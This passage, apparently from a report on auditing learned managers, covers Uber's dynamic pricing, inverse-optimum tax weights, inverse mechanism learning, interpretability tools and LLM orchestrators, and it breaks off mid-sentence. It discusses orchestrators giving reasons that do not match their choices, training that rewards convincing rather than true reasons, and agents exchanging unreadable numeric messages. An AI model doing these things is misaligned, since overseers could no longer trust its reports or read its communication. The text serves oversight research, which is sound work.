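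Thresholds in the manager's own rule are a better source, because they produce such cases all the time. Suppose a platform calculates price multipliers exactly but rounds them to one decimal place, so 1.24 becomes 1.2 and 1.26 becomes 1.3. Conditions are almost the same in both cases, so if fewer people book at 1.3, the price is probably the reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) used such a design in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* to estimate how demand responds to price from almost 50 million Uber observations. They calculated that UberX rides in four American cities in 2015 were worth about $2.9 billion more to passengers than they cost.

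Outsiders can't repeat this with simulated phones because it requires individual records from inside the company. But a regulator who can't obtain or interpret the network might ask for these records instead.

### What drivers' own records revealed

Workers can obtain some internal data without a regulator's help. In Britain and the EU, people have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, has requested this data from Uber for hundreds of drivers. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed the responses for 258 British drivers, which cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each response came as 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their timestamps.

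They wanted to know what changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing, starting in London in February 2023. Until then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber advertised that it kept 25 per cent. Now it sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. But the fares were in the data Uber had to hand over.

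Uber still kept 25 per cent of the fare on average, as the company says, but its share varied widely between trips. The median was 29 per cent. On some trips Uber kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. When fares were higher, Uber tended to keep a larger share and the driver tended to earn less per minute. The amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 per hour of driving between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change. The average share stayed the same although the policy had changed, just as the rotating and excluding managers produced the same totals with different policies.

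Hourly pay fell as well. If waiting for a trip counts as work, pay fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. By Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues also tried to recover the pay rule with regressions that predicted the driver's pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. They then tested the regression fitted to one year's trips on trips from another year.

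| Trips used to fit the regression | Trips it had to predict | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

A negative R² means that always guessing the average would have been more accurate. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned about which trips pay well became much less useful in 2023, though they could gradually learn the new pattern. Anyone with two years of records can use this test to check whether a manager's rule has changed.

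The last row doesn't fit their conclusion, though. If the new pay rule had little in common with the old one, a regression on trips from 2019 shouldn't have predicted pay in 2024 so well. An R² of −54 usually means some input took values far outside its earlier range. A new pay rule could cause that, but so could a change in how Uber records its data. At least one field did change: it had contained the passenger's fare, but contained something else from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began. The evidence that Uber now splits fares differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that pay became unpredictable.

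The evidence on the split is also stronger than the evidence on hourly pay, because the split is part of the intervention itself and the records contain it. Hourly pay is an effect, and the researchers say they can't separate the influence of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as in the number of drivers. The drivers who sign up with Worker Info Exchange may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber rejected the findings, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

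The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, has gone further and inferred an aim. It calls the study the most comprehensive British evidence on dynamic pay and describes such pay as a system that keeps testing what rates workers will accept. The records are compatible with this, but also with a system whose only aim is to find a driver for every trip. To tell these apart, one could check whether drivers who accept low offers are later offered less for similar trips.

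One of the drivers wondered in a workshop whether he was getting no offers because he had just rejected two. Binns and colleagues found that the drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more offers, but the difference was small, and people who get good offers naturally accept more of them. An experiment could test whether declining offers leads to fewer offers later. For one week, a random half of a group of drivers would decline every fifth offer while the others accepted everything. The next week, everyone would accept everything, and the researchers would compare how many offers each half received. The drivers would lose some income, which a union could reimburse.

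### Working out the aim from a tax rate

Experiments like this can establish a rule, but one rule can serve several aims, as the fishing ban showed. Economists who study taxation infer the aim from the rule with what they call the inverse-optimum method. It calculates the objective for which a government's actual tax rates would be best, whereas the usual theory starts from the objective and calculates the best rates. Hendren, in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, describes the results as the weights that "would rationalize the status quo tax schedule as optimal".

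A welfare weight, g, is the value the government places on one more euro for a certain person, measured in euros of public money. If g is 1, the government values a euro in that person's pocket as much as a euro in the treasury, and if g is 0, it places no value on the person's gain.

Saez (2000) derived a simple formula for the best tax rate on high incomes, and we can solve it for g. Let τ be the tax rate on income above a threshold z*, and let z be the average income of the people above it. We follow the method in Diamond and Saez (2011), *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas*, and suppose the government raises τ by a small amount Δτ. For each top earner, three things happen.

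1. If nobody changes their behaviour, the government collects Δτ(z − z*) more.
2. The top earner loses the same amount, which the government counts as a loss of gΔτ(z − z*).
3. The top earner works less or declares less. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share people keep, 1 − τ, rises by 1 per cent. Income therefore falls by ezΔτ/(1 − τ), and the government loses τ times that.

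If τ was already the best rate, these effects cancel out:

(1 − g)(z − z*) = τez/(1 − τ)

The Pareto parameter a = z/(z − z*) describes how quickly high incomes thin out towards the top. Dividing both sides by z − z* gives

g = 1 − τae/(1 − τ)

With τ = 0.5, a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, the implied weight is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 euros and the average income above it is 300,000, so that a equals 1.5. One more percentage point of tax takes 2,000 euros from the average top earner. They keep 49 cents of each additional euro instead of 50, a drop of 2 per cent, so their income falls by 0.5 per cent, or 1,500 euros. The treasury loses about 750 euros of tax on that income, which reduces its gain to about 1,250. A government that considers 50 per cent the best rate must therefore value 2,000 euros for top earners the same as 1,250 euros for itself, which gives a weight of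 1,250/2,000 = 0.625.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table keeps τ = 0.5 and a = 1.5.

| Elasticity e | Implied weight on top earners |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −3.5 |

The last two elasticities are the conflicting values from Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy. An auditor who used either would conclude that the manager aims to make top earners worse off, even at some cost to the treasury. Training on a sensible objective is very unlikely to produce such an aim, so a negative weight usually indicates that one of the auditor's assumptions is wrong.

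The inferred weights depend on which choices the agents are assumed to make, as well as on the elasticity. Diamond and Saez give two formulas for the rate at which a government should withdraw benefits from people who start to earn. Suppose that rate is 80 per cent and the relevant elasticity is 0.5. If people adjust how much they work, the implied weight on those without work is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = 3, so the government looks generous. If people choose only whether to work, the implied weight on low-paid workers is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8/0.2 = −1, so the government looks hostile to the working poor under the same policy.

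The method's most important assumption is that the manager optimises. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, call a tax system optimal if no small reform that keeps the budget balanced can increase the weighted sum of people's gains and losses. A learned manager may not meet this condition because its training ended too early. The method would still return a weight for it, and nothing in the result would show that the weight doesn't describe anyone's aim.

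Even then, the number has a more modest meaning. Hendren points out that the weights equal the cost to the government of giving one more dollar to people at each income level, and he estimated these costs from all American income tax returns for 2012. In the example, taking 2,000 euros from a top earner raises 1,250 euros for the treasury, whether or not anybody planned it that way. We can interpret this cost as evidence of the manager's aim only if we assume that the manager is optimising.

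Economists have extended the method beyond a single tax rate. In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) apply it to public debt and to taxes on capital, consumption and labour. In an earlier version, they found that the French system puts more emphasis on people with low incomes than the American one. Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, use simulations instead of a formula. For each percentile of the income distribution, they simulate the cost of giving people 100 euros more, including the cost of changes in how much they work.

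Such a simulation would suit learned managers, most of which come with a simulator. Engineers could change a manager's tax schedule slightly, let the simulated agents adapt, and measure the cost directly. No published study appears to have applied the inverse-optimum method to a learned manager. The tax manager of Zheng and colleagues would be an ideal test because its objective is on record, so anyone could check whether the method recovers it. The method would probably succeed in their simplest economies, where the manager's taxes match the theoretical optimum. The economy with trade and house-building would be a harder test. If the method failed there, regulators would have little reason to trust it on a platform whose objective outsiders don't know.

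### When only the agents' actions are visible

To use the inverse-optimum method, an observer has to know the tax rates. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to manage without any record of the interventions. Their observer sees only what each agent did, round after round, and wants to know how the hidden payoffs depend on everyone's actions. In the economists' sense of the word, she is looking for the mechanism:

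M(a₁, …, aₙ) = (r₁, …, rₙ)

Here aᵢ is the action of agent i and rᵢ is its reward. The way agents change their behaviour as they learn reveals something about their rewards. If a fishing crew gradually moves to larger catches, larger catches probably bring higher rewards. Differentiable Inverse Mechanism Learning (DIML) looks for the rewards that make the observed changes in behaviour most likely.

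1. The program starts with a candidate mechanism, a neural network with arbitrary weights θ.
2. For each agent and each round, it keeps the other agents' actual actions fixed and uses the candidate to calculate what the agent would have received for every action open to it. These are the counterfactual payoffs uᵢ(a).
3. It assumes that each agent keeps a score for every action and updates it by Qᵢ(a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(a) + αuᵢ(a), where α is the speed of learning.
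4. It assumes that the agent then chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQᵢ(a)). A high β means that the agent nearly always picks the action with the best score. With a small probability ε, it picks at random instead.
5. The likelihood of the candidate is the product of the probabilities of all the actions that the agents really took.
6. All of these steps are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the likelihood. It adjusts the weights in the direction that increases the likelihood and returns to step 2.

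Suppose two crews can each land 1 or 2 tonnes a day, and yesterday the second crew landed 1. One candidate mechanism would have paid the first crew 3 for landing 1 tonne and 4 for landing 2. If all scores start at 0, α = 0.5, β = 1 and there are no random choices, the first crew's scores are now 1.5 and 2, and its probability of landing 2 tonnes today is 62 per cent. Under a candidate with the two payments swapped, that probability is 38 per cent. If the crew lands 2 tonnes, that is slight evidence for the first candidate, and such evidence adds up over many days.

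In step 3, the simulated agents update their scores for all actions, including those they didn't take, as if they knew the reward each would have earned. This is a strong assumption, because a driver who accepts a trip never learns what she would have earned by waiting for the next one.

### What choices can reveal

An and Du prove what such data can determine in a simplified case, in which agents respond directly to the payoffs and don't keep scores. Hold the other agents' actions fixed, and let an agent choose action a with probability P(a) = exp(βu(a))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then for any two actions a and b,

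P(a)/P(b) = exp(βu(a))/exp(βu(b)) = exp(β(u(a) − u(b)))

ln(P(a)/P(b)) = β(u(a) − u(b))

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) · ln(P(a)/P(b))

So if we know β, the choice probabilities determine every difference between payoffs. For example, if β is 1 and a crew lands 2 tonnes on 73 per cent of days and 1 tonne on the other 27 per cent, the crew's payoff from the larger catch is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

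The payoffs themselves remain unknown, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The crew would behave the same whether the two catches paid 0 and 1 or 1,000 and 1,001. A regulator therefore couldn't infer from workers' choices whether a platform pays less than the minimum wage. The unknown amount can also vary with what the other agents do. If the manager fines the first crew whenever the second one overfishes, regardless of what the first crew does, the fine doesn't affect the first crew's choices and can't be inferred from them.

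If β is also unknown, the choices don't determine the scale of the difference. The same choices imply a difference of 1 if β is 1 and 2 if β is 0.5.

### Four experiments and a wrong assumption

An and Du tested DIML on simulated agents that learn in the way it assumes. They measured how far the recovered payoff differences were from the true ones. They also simulated the agents with new learning settings under both the true and the recovered mechanism, and compared the behaviour.

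| Hidden mechanism | Agents | Actions per agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neural network | 4 | 5 | DIML had the lowest errors of all methods |
| Congestion toll | 3 | 7 | A model with the right formula was nearly exact; DIML was competitive |
| Public-goods subsidy | 3 | 7 | Same as for the toll |
| Random neural network that counts how many agents choose each action | 40 to 300 | 10 to 40 | Payoff errors stayed very small; predictions of behaviour got worse as groups grew |

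In the experiment with four agents, DIML did better than a method that estimates a separate payoff for every combination of actions. That method can represent any mechanism, but there are 625 combinations with four payoffs each, and the agents probably tried many of them only rarely. A neural network can estimate the payoffs of rare combinations from similar ones. The largest groups have far too many combinations to estimate separately, and the problem is manageable only because each agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many agents choose each action.

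A version of DIML that assumed the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong β, made predictions of behaviour that were far off in every experiment that included it. With the four-agent network, its errors also grew during training.

The crew that lands 2 tonnes on 73 per cent of days shows why this is dangerous. An auditor who believes that β is 0.5 when it is really 1 will estimate a payoff difference of 2 instead of 1. The two errors cancel, so his model still predicts 73 and 27 per cent, and he cannot detect the mistake from how well it fits the data. The mistake shows up only when he predicts the behaviour of agents with a different β. His error is mild, because he has the right kind of learning and is wrong about only one number. With human drivers, the model also leaves out that they swap tips in online forums, hold out for better offers or quit.

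### Incentives or tastes

DIML also recovers something narrower than a manager's policy, because it assumes a fixed link between actions and payoffs. A learned manager changes its interventions with the situation and may be retrained every week. An and Du describe a version in which payoffs also depend on the state of the world, but they leave mechanisms that change over time to future research. An observer could apply DIML to each week separately and then regress the recovered payoffs on each week's situation, but this would require many agents to explore many actions within a single week.

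A more basic problem is that agents have preferences of their own. An action's value to an agent is the manager's incentive plus how much the agent likes the action, and the agent's choices depend only on that sum. If drivers pick airport trips over city trips 73 per cent of the time, the platform may be paying an undisclosed airport bonus, or the drivers may just like driving on the motorway. DIML has no term for such preferences, so its estimate of the platform's incentive would include the entire difference. An and Du criticise earlier methods for treating incentives as if they were the agents' own preferences, but their method makes the opposite mistake. Their experiments can't reveal it, because the simulated agents have no preferences beyond the payoffs.

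An observer can separate the two if she also sees the same agents without the manager. Suppose drivers still choose the airport 62 per cent of the time on a day when the platform's bonuses are switched off. With β = 1, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.5, so half of the original difference comes from the drivers' own preferences and half from the platform. This works only if their tastes and their β are the same on both days. With drivers, the observer has to wait for an outage or the launch of a new pricing system to make this comparison. It is much easier with software agents, because an auditor with access to them can run copies without the manager as often as she likes.

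## The case for examining the manager's network and its stated reasons

A log covers only the situations that have come up, but a manager's network determines what it would do in all the others. In the priority-score example, the auditor couldn't tell whether the platform used drivers' acceptance rates or their night work, because the two numbers were equal in every record. With a copy of the network, she could quickly find out by entering an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a night share of 0.1. Some researchers therefore argue that anyone who can get the network should study it directly.

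If a manager treats someone harshly only when several unusual things coincide, an auditor who tries made-up inputs at random will probably miss it. Between its inputs and its output, a network calculates layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the auditor can tell from these which conditions the network distinguishes, she learns which inputs are worth trying.

Poupart and colleagues make this case for multi-agent learning in general. They favour what they call direct interpretability, which explains a trained network as it is. In their view, policies that people can read from the start are often too rigid for complex tasks with many agents, and extracting a simple policy from a network gets harder as that policy has to cover more of the network's behaviour. They propose research directions for agents, teams and training, but report no experiments and propose nothing specific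 to managers. Still, a manager's network has the same parts as any other, so the methods should work there too.

### What each method could show

Relevance propagation divides one output of a network among its inputs, working backwards layer by layer. Each unit passes its share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose a matching network gives a driver a priority of 10, with one internal unit contributing 8 and another 2. Three quarters of the first unit's input comes from her acceptance rate and one quarter from her night work, while the second unit responds only to her distance from the passenger. Acceptance rate then gets 6 of the 10 points, night work 2 and distance 2.

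A platform could use such figures when a driver asks for the reasons behind a decision. The figures describe only that decision and don't show what would happen if she changed something. If the first unit works like a threshold, accepting a few more trips might make no difference. The method is more useful to an auditor who applies it to thousands of decisions. Poupart and colleagues mention earlier work in which a program grouped decisions with similar relevance to find cases where a network relies on a coincidence in its training data. In a neural version of Trott and colleagues' pandemic policy, for instance, a large group of decisions based mostly on the date would point to the flaw they found by reading weights.

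Sparse autoencoders look for quantities that the network has worked out for itself. An autoencoder is a second network, which rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features f and then reconstructs them:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Training chooses W, b, V and c to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero, so that each situation involves only a few of them. In practice, trainers also limit the size of V, since otherwise training could shrink the features and enlarge V to compensate, without setting more features to zero. People then name each feature by looking at the situations in which it is highest. In the shared-pool manager, they might find a feature that is high only for players who have received nothing for several rounds. That would suggest the manager's memory records how long an exclusion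 has lasted, and it might explain the generous offer at the end.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a quantity that somebody already cares about. A regulator who suspects that a manager disadvantages women could fit a probe to predict drivers' sex. If it predicted well, the activations would contain information about sex, although the network never receives it as an input. But that information might be there only because women in this city drive less at night, and the network may never use it.

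Whether a network uses what its activations contain is a causal question, and activation patching addresses it. With the shared-pool manager, it would go like this:

1. Run the network on a game in which the pool holds 180 units, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same game with the pool at 100 units. The offers are now less equal.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one group of activations with the saved values from the first.

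If the offers become nearly as equal as in the first run, these activations carry the effect of the pool's size. Koster and colleagues already used false readings to show that the pool affects the offers. Patching would also show where in the network this happens and whether the same activations cause the exclusions. Circuit discovery repeats the procedure across many connections and discards those that make no difference, leaving a small part of the network that produces the behaviour.

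Steering changes the manager's activations to change its policy. An engineer averages the activations from rounds in which the manager was generous, subtracts the average from rounds in which it was strict, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the manager runs. Poupart and colleagues cite work that used steering to make an agent favour different goals, and they suggest making agents more cooperative in the same way. An operator could use it to make a manager more lenient without retraining it. However, the players would respond to the new offers, and nothing inside the network guarantees that they would return enough to sustain the pool.

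Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that some popular methods have produced convincing illusions, that explanations often have little predictive power, and that there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers could create one for managers by training a network to follow the 80-offer rule from the ride-hailing example. They could then give the network to analysts who don't know the rule. The analysts might well find the threshold, but they would have more trouble finding the permanent exclusion, because it comes from how the platform counts offers and isn't in the network.

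More generally, a perfect account of the manager's network gives π_G but not how the managed agents respond. Many training methods also train a value network, which may contain some of this information, since some value networks estimate the future score of each possible intervention. Suppose the fishing manager's value network estimates that lifting the ban on 3 tonnes would cause the stock to collapse. Then the crews in training probably took as much as they were allowed. If it estimates that lifting the ban would make no difference, the crews probably stopped at 2 tonnes anyway. An auditor could use these estimates to recover the unstated assumption about the crews, although the estimates are unreliable for interventions that the manager rarely tried.

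### Concepts fixed in advance

People have to guess what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means. With a concept bottleneck, people name the concepts before training. One layer of the network is trained to predict these concepts, and the network chooses its action from the predictions.

Researchers first tried this on teams of agents. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a workshop paper by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, also describes the method from Grupen's thesis of tampering with concepts to expose coordination and idle agents. In the paper, this method distinguished games that require coordination from games in which the agents had learned to coordinate without needing to. The policies with bottlenecks performed as well as ordinary ones.

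Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a way around the bottleneck, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything a policy needs. Their network works as follows:

x = encoder(observation)

action probabilities = head(concepts(x), residual(x))

The residual carries whatever the concepts leave out. During training, an expert supplies the correct concept values, and a separate term in the training objective penalizes wrong predictions of them. Another step removes correlations between the residual and the concepts so that the residual doesn't simply duplicate them. Because this step removes only linear correlations, the residual could still contain some information about the concepts.

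They tested this on a game of tag between two teams of two, three or five robots. The attackers try to reach a goal, and the defenders, the only team they trained, try to tag them first. The concepts included which attacker a defender should pursue, whether that attacker was in range, and whether the attackers were coming from the left or right. When the network got a concept wrong, a person could overwrite the value, and the network acted on the correction. This helped with the errors that appeared when the policies moved from the simulator to real robots. The researchers report that their policies outperformed standard ones and trained more steadily.

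Human reviewers could correct the concepts in such a layer. For example, if one concept is "declines offers by choice", a reviewer who learns that a driver's phone was broken could set that concept to false and check whether the driver's priority recovers.

The drawback is that people have to name the concepts in advance and label many training cases. They can easily leave out something important, as with the measurements for the traffic formulas. If nobody lists how long a driver has gone without work, the network either ignores it or sends it through the residual. Zabounidis and colleagues conjecture that a larger residual makes a policy less interpretable, since the network then depends less on the named concepts, but they leave a full test to later work. The residual's size matters for managers because an operator could truthfully say that its manager uses ten readable concepts even when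 most of the decision goes through the residual.

### What an orchestrator puts on record

An orchestrator of language-model agents writes its instructions in words, so people can log and read everything it sends to other agents. This might seem to make such examination unnecessary.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys research on training multi-agent systems. An orchestration trace is a graph of events, such as creating an agent, sending a message, using a tool or returning a result, with arrows showing which event depended on which. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions and checks which of them researchers have trained in a selection of 84 works up to May 2026.

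| Decision | In a loan assessment, for example | Do any of the surveyed methods train it? |
|---|---|---|
| When to create an agent | Does this application need a fraud check? | Yes |
| Whom to delegate to | Which model should do the check? | Yes |
| How to communicate | What should the checker know about the applicant? | Yes |
| How to aggregate | What if two agents disagree about her income? | Yes |
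| When to stop | Is the evidence sufficient for an answer? | None explicitly, according to Zhang |

The last row needs a qualification. Zhang writes that adding a stop action to an orchestrator and training it on a return adjusted for cost would be a first. But a system in the survey itself appears to do this. Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, describe Puppeteer, an orchestrator that repeatedly chooses which agent acts next. One of the agents is a Terminator, which ends the work. The reward at the last step T and at each earlier step t is

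R_T = r − λC_T

R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t

C_t = F · log(1 + t/φ)

Here r scores the answer from 0 to 1, C_t is the penalty for step t, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. F reflects the computing power used, and φ is the maximum number of steps. In the study, λ is 0.1 and a chain has at most four steps. If F is 1 and we ignore the discount, steps 3 and 4 reduce the reward by 0.056 and 0.069. Continuing from step 2 to step 4 therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Training on this reward teaches the orchestrator when to stop, even if stopping is just one of the agents it can choose.

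Traces can also be too long for anyone to read many of them. According to Zhang, the Chinese company Moonshot reports that it trained its Kimi Agent Swarm to create up to 100 agents and take 1,500 coordinated steps on one task, and that the next version reaches 300 agents and 4,000 steps. Researchers therefore summarise such traces, and the summaries may introduce errors of interpretation.

### What the shape of a trace can hide

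Moonshot's training is designed to keep the orchestrator from working alone without creating any agents, and from creating many agents that contribute nothing. The orchestrator earned one extra reward for working in parallel and another meant to discourage pointless parallel work, and both shrank to zero during training. According to Zhang, an orchestrator can go back to working alone as the extra rewards disappear. Counting the agents in the trace immediately shows whether the orchestrator worked alone, but someone has to check what the agents accomplished to tell whether they contributed anything.

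Dang and colleagues analyzed Puppeteer in more detail. They gave it either a pool of large models or a pool of small ones, and tested it on arithmetic, exam questions, programming and writing. With the large models, its average score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 during training while it used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. It also called fewer agents, which suggests that it learned to stop earlier. With the small models, it called about the same number of agents, and saved tokens mostly by choosing agents that use fewer of them.

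They then drew each trace as a graph, with a point for every agent and an arrow from each agent to the next one to act. As training went on, the graphs became denser (a larger share of the possible arrows occurred) and contained more cycles. The researchers interpret the cycles as agents verifying and refining each other's work.

A more mundane explanation fits the same graphs. Suppose the orchestrator makes four calls. If it calls A, B, C and D in turn, the graph has no cycle and 3 of 12 possible arrows, a density of 0.25. If it calls A, B, A and B, the graph has both possible arrows, which form a cycle, and a density of 1. An orchestrator that had learned only to favor two good, low-compute agents would therefore produce denser graphs with more cycles, even if neither agent checked the other's work. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to read what the agents wrote on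 their second turn.

The same trace can look like a success or a failure. In one of Puppeteer's examples, a single agent eventually does all the work, which Dang and colleagues regard as more efficient coordination. Zhang lists something very similar as a training failure, in which the orchestrator sends nearly everything to one agent that is slightly better than the others. To tell which description is right, we would need to know how well the other agents would have done, and the trace doesn't record that.

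Many orchestrators learn while the agents below them stay fixed, which makes their traces easier to interpret. When Puppeteer's traces change during training, the orchestrator must have changed. In systems that train the orchestrator and agents together, the orchestrator may call an agent less often because that agent got worse.

Better summaries would help too. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, turn records of teams without a central controller into diagrams of which tasks came before which. A program answers questions such as why two agents didn't do a certain task, using "may" when the order of events is uncertain. In user studies, people answered more questions about the agents correctly with this help. The approach needs no access to the networks, so it could probably work on orchestration traces, but the largest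 test had 9 agents and 19 tasks.

### Running the plan that the orchestrator didn't choose

To measure what one of an orchestrator's decisions contributed, we have to compare the expected result R with and without it, from the same starting point:

E[R | history, new agent] − E[R | history, no new agent]

As Zhang points out, when an orchestrator creates an agent, it leaves no record of how the task would have gone without that agent. The simplest solution is to run the task without the agent as well.

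Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, do this during training. Their orchestrator writes a complete plan before any work starts. For each agent, the plan gives a duty, the size of the model that should do it, and the other agents whose results it receives. On a school maths problem about oranges, for example, one agent analyses how the oranges are divided, another calculates how many are left, and a third verifies the answer. The training program changes one field of the plan, runs both versions and subtracts the rewards:

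ΔR = R(original plan) − R(edited plan)

It replaces a specific duty with a generic one, swaps a model for the next smaller one, or stops one agent from receiving another's results. If ΔR is positive, training makes the original wording of the edited field more likely, and if ΔR is negative, training makes the edited wording more likely. This signal doesn't affect the rest of the plan.

Adding the comparison to the orchestrator's training raised accuracy by 1.24 percentage points on general exam questions, 0.92 on school maths and 0.79 on algebra, and cut token use by 15.5, 10.2 and 31.7 per cent respectively. Early in training, cutting off an agent from another's results changed the reward most, so at that stage the flow of information mattered more than the duties or the models.

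COLLATOR makes these comparisons only during training, but an auditor could use them on a finished orchestrator. She would have to look at the parts of the reward separately, because the reward combines correct answers with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for complicated plans. If the verifier loses access to the calculation and the answer is still correct, the edited plan gets the higher reward because it uses fewer tokens, even though the verifier might have caught an error on another problem. Changing one field at a time also misses redundancy, since removing either of two verifiers may make no difference even when removing both would.

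The comparison shows the effect of a field, but not why the orchestrator filled it in that way. An orchestrator might always include a verifier because plans with verifiers were common early in its training, and ΔR would be just as positive as if it had included one because the problem was difficult.

### Whether stated reasons match the delegation

Orchestrators differ greatly in what they record about their decisions. The orchestrator in *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) can only delegate or finish. To delegate, it specifies an instruction, the background information the new agent will receive, the tools it may use, and the model that will run it. The system builds the agent from exactly these four items, so the record of what the orchestrator delegated is accurate by construction.

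This orchestrator learns in two ways, one of which can also be read. In that method, a language model studies earlier attempts and edits the orchestrator's written instructions, while the orchestrator's weights stay the same. Anyone can compare the instructions before and after. On a benchmark of practical research tasks, this method raised success by about 3 per cent and cut the average cost by 18.5 per cent. The other method trains the weights on examples of good delegation and leaves nothing comparable to read.

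*Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It presents HALO, a system that uses 21 specialised agents to turn descriptions in ordinary language into formally checked plans. A small model replaces the large language model that used to choose the next agent. It outputs a single token, the agent's number, while three fixed rules handle obvious cases such as repairing a syntax error. The system succeeds at least as often as it did when GPT-5-mini chose the agents, and orchestration costs 0.4 cents per task instead of 18. But the small model's output includes no reason for its choice. The model learned by imitating GPT-5-mini's choices in attempts that ended in a valid plan, so the most anyone can say about a choice is that it resembles choices that preceded success, some of which may have been unnecessary.

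If another language model explained HALO's choices, Rudin's objection would apply to its explanations, because they would not come from the model that made the choices.

When an orchestrator states its reasons, people need to check them, because no part of the system acts on them. Suppose an orchestrator writes that it gave a table of figures to agent B because B is the best at statistics. A language model can write this sentence whether or not B's skill affected the choice. An auditor can check the reason by changing the factor it names, in this case by swapping the agents' descriptions so that agent A is now the statistician. If the table still goes to B, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete.

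She can also change something that never appears in the orchestrator's stated reasons, such as the order in which its instructions list the agents. Suppose it picks A in 80 of 100 tasks when A comes first and in 30 of the same tasks when B comes first. If it always makes the same choice for the same input, the order changed its choice in at least 50 tasks. If the order appears in none of its reasons, at least half of them leave out something the choice depended on.

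It also matters when the orchestrator writes its reasons. Reasons written after a choice can't have influenced it. If the reasons come first, the auditor can replace the text with an argument for A and let the orchestrator continue from there. If it still picks B, the text probably had little influence. In these tests, the auditor changes what goes into the decision and observes which agent gets the job, whereas COLLATOR edits the orchestrator's plan and measures the reward.

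An orchestrator that passes has given good reasons on those tasks, but further training could change that. If the operator rewards reasons that reviewers find convincing, training will favour convincing reasons, whether or not they are true. To improve performance, developers may also have agents communicate without text. Zhang describes a method, LatentMAS, in which agents exchange lists of numbers, with a reported gain of 14.6 per cent and no additional training. A trace of such a system would show which agents contacted which, but people couldn't read what they exchanged.

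The network itself would then be the main thing left to examine. Even when an orchestrator gives its reasons in words, relevance propagation could show whether the passage it cites contributed to the choice. Poupart and colleagues propose something similar for monitoring conversations between agents. HALO would be a convenient place to start because it runs on a single local graphics processor and its entire decision is one of 21 numbers. An analyst could patch its activations and see immediately whether the choice of agent changes. An operator that rents a large model from another company usually can't do this, because the company returns only the model's text, not its activations.

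## The case for limiting and testing the manager without explaining it

An operator that can't inspect its orchestrator's network can still limit what the orchestrator does and measure the results. Institutions already govern many things this way without being able to explain them. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they work, relying on dose limits and records of patients' outcomes. American stock exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, whatever made the trading algorithms sell. Learned managers treat their own agents in much the same way. The manager of Oesterle and colleagues has no access to its agents' goals or strategies, so it forbids some of their actions and observes what happens. A regulator could likewise restrict the manager's actions and observe the results.

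The main advantage of a limit is that it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A separate program that checks each decision before it takes effect keeps working when the operator retrains the network, as Uber does every week. For example, under the traffic formula for a junction in Hangzhou, a driver on a side street might have to wait until the main road was almost empty. If the signal box never keeps a light red for more than two minutes, the driver gets through, whichever formula or network controls the junction.

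Limiting the manager without explaining it works only if someone enforces the limit and the limit covers the harm in question. Oesterle (2024) writes in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* that enforcement ultimately rests on physical power. Digital platforms have that power over the software they host, but enforcement is much harder in physical systems.

### Average costs and single decisions

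Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit into training. Besides the reward rₜ, the engineers define a cost cₜ for each step and a cap d, and look for the policy π_G that solves

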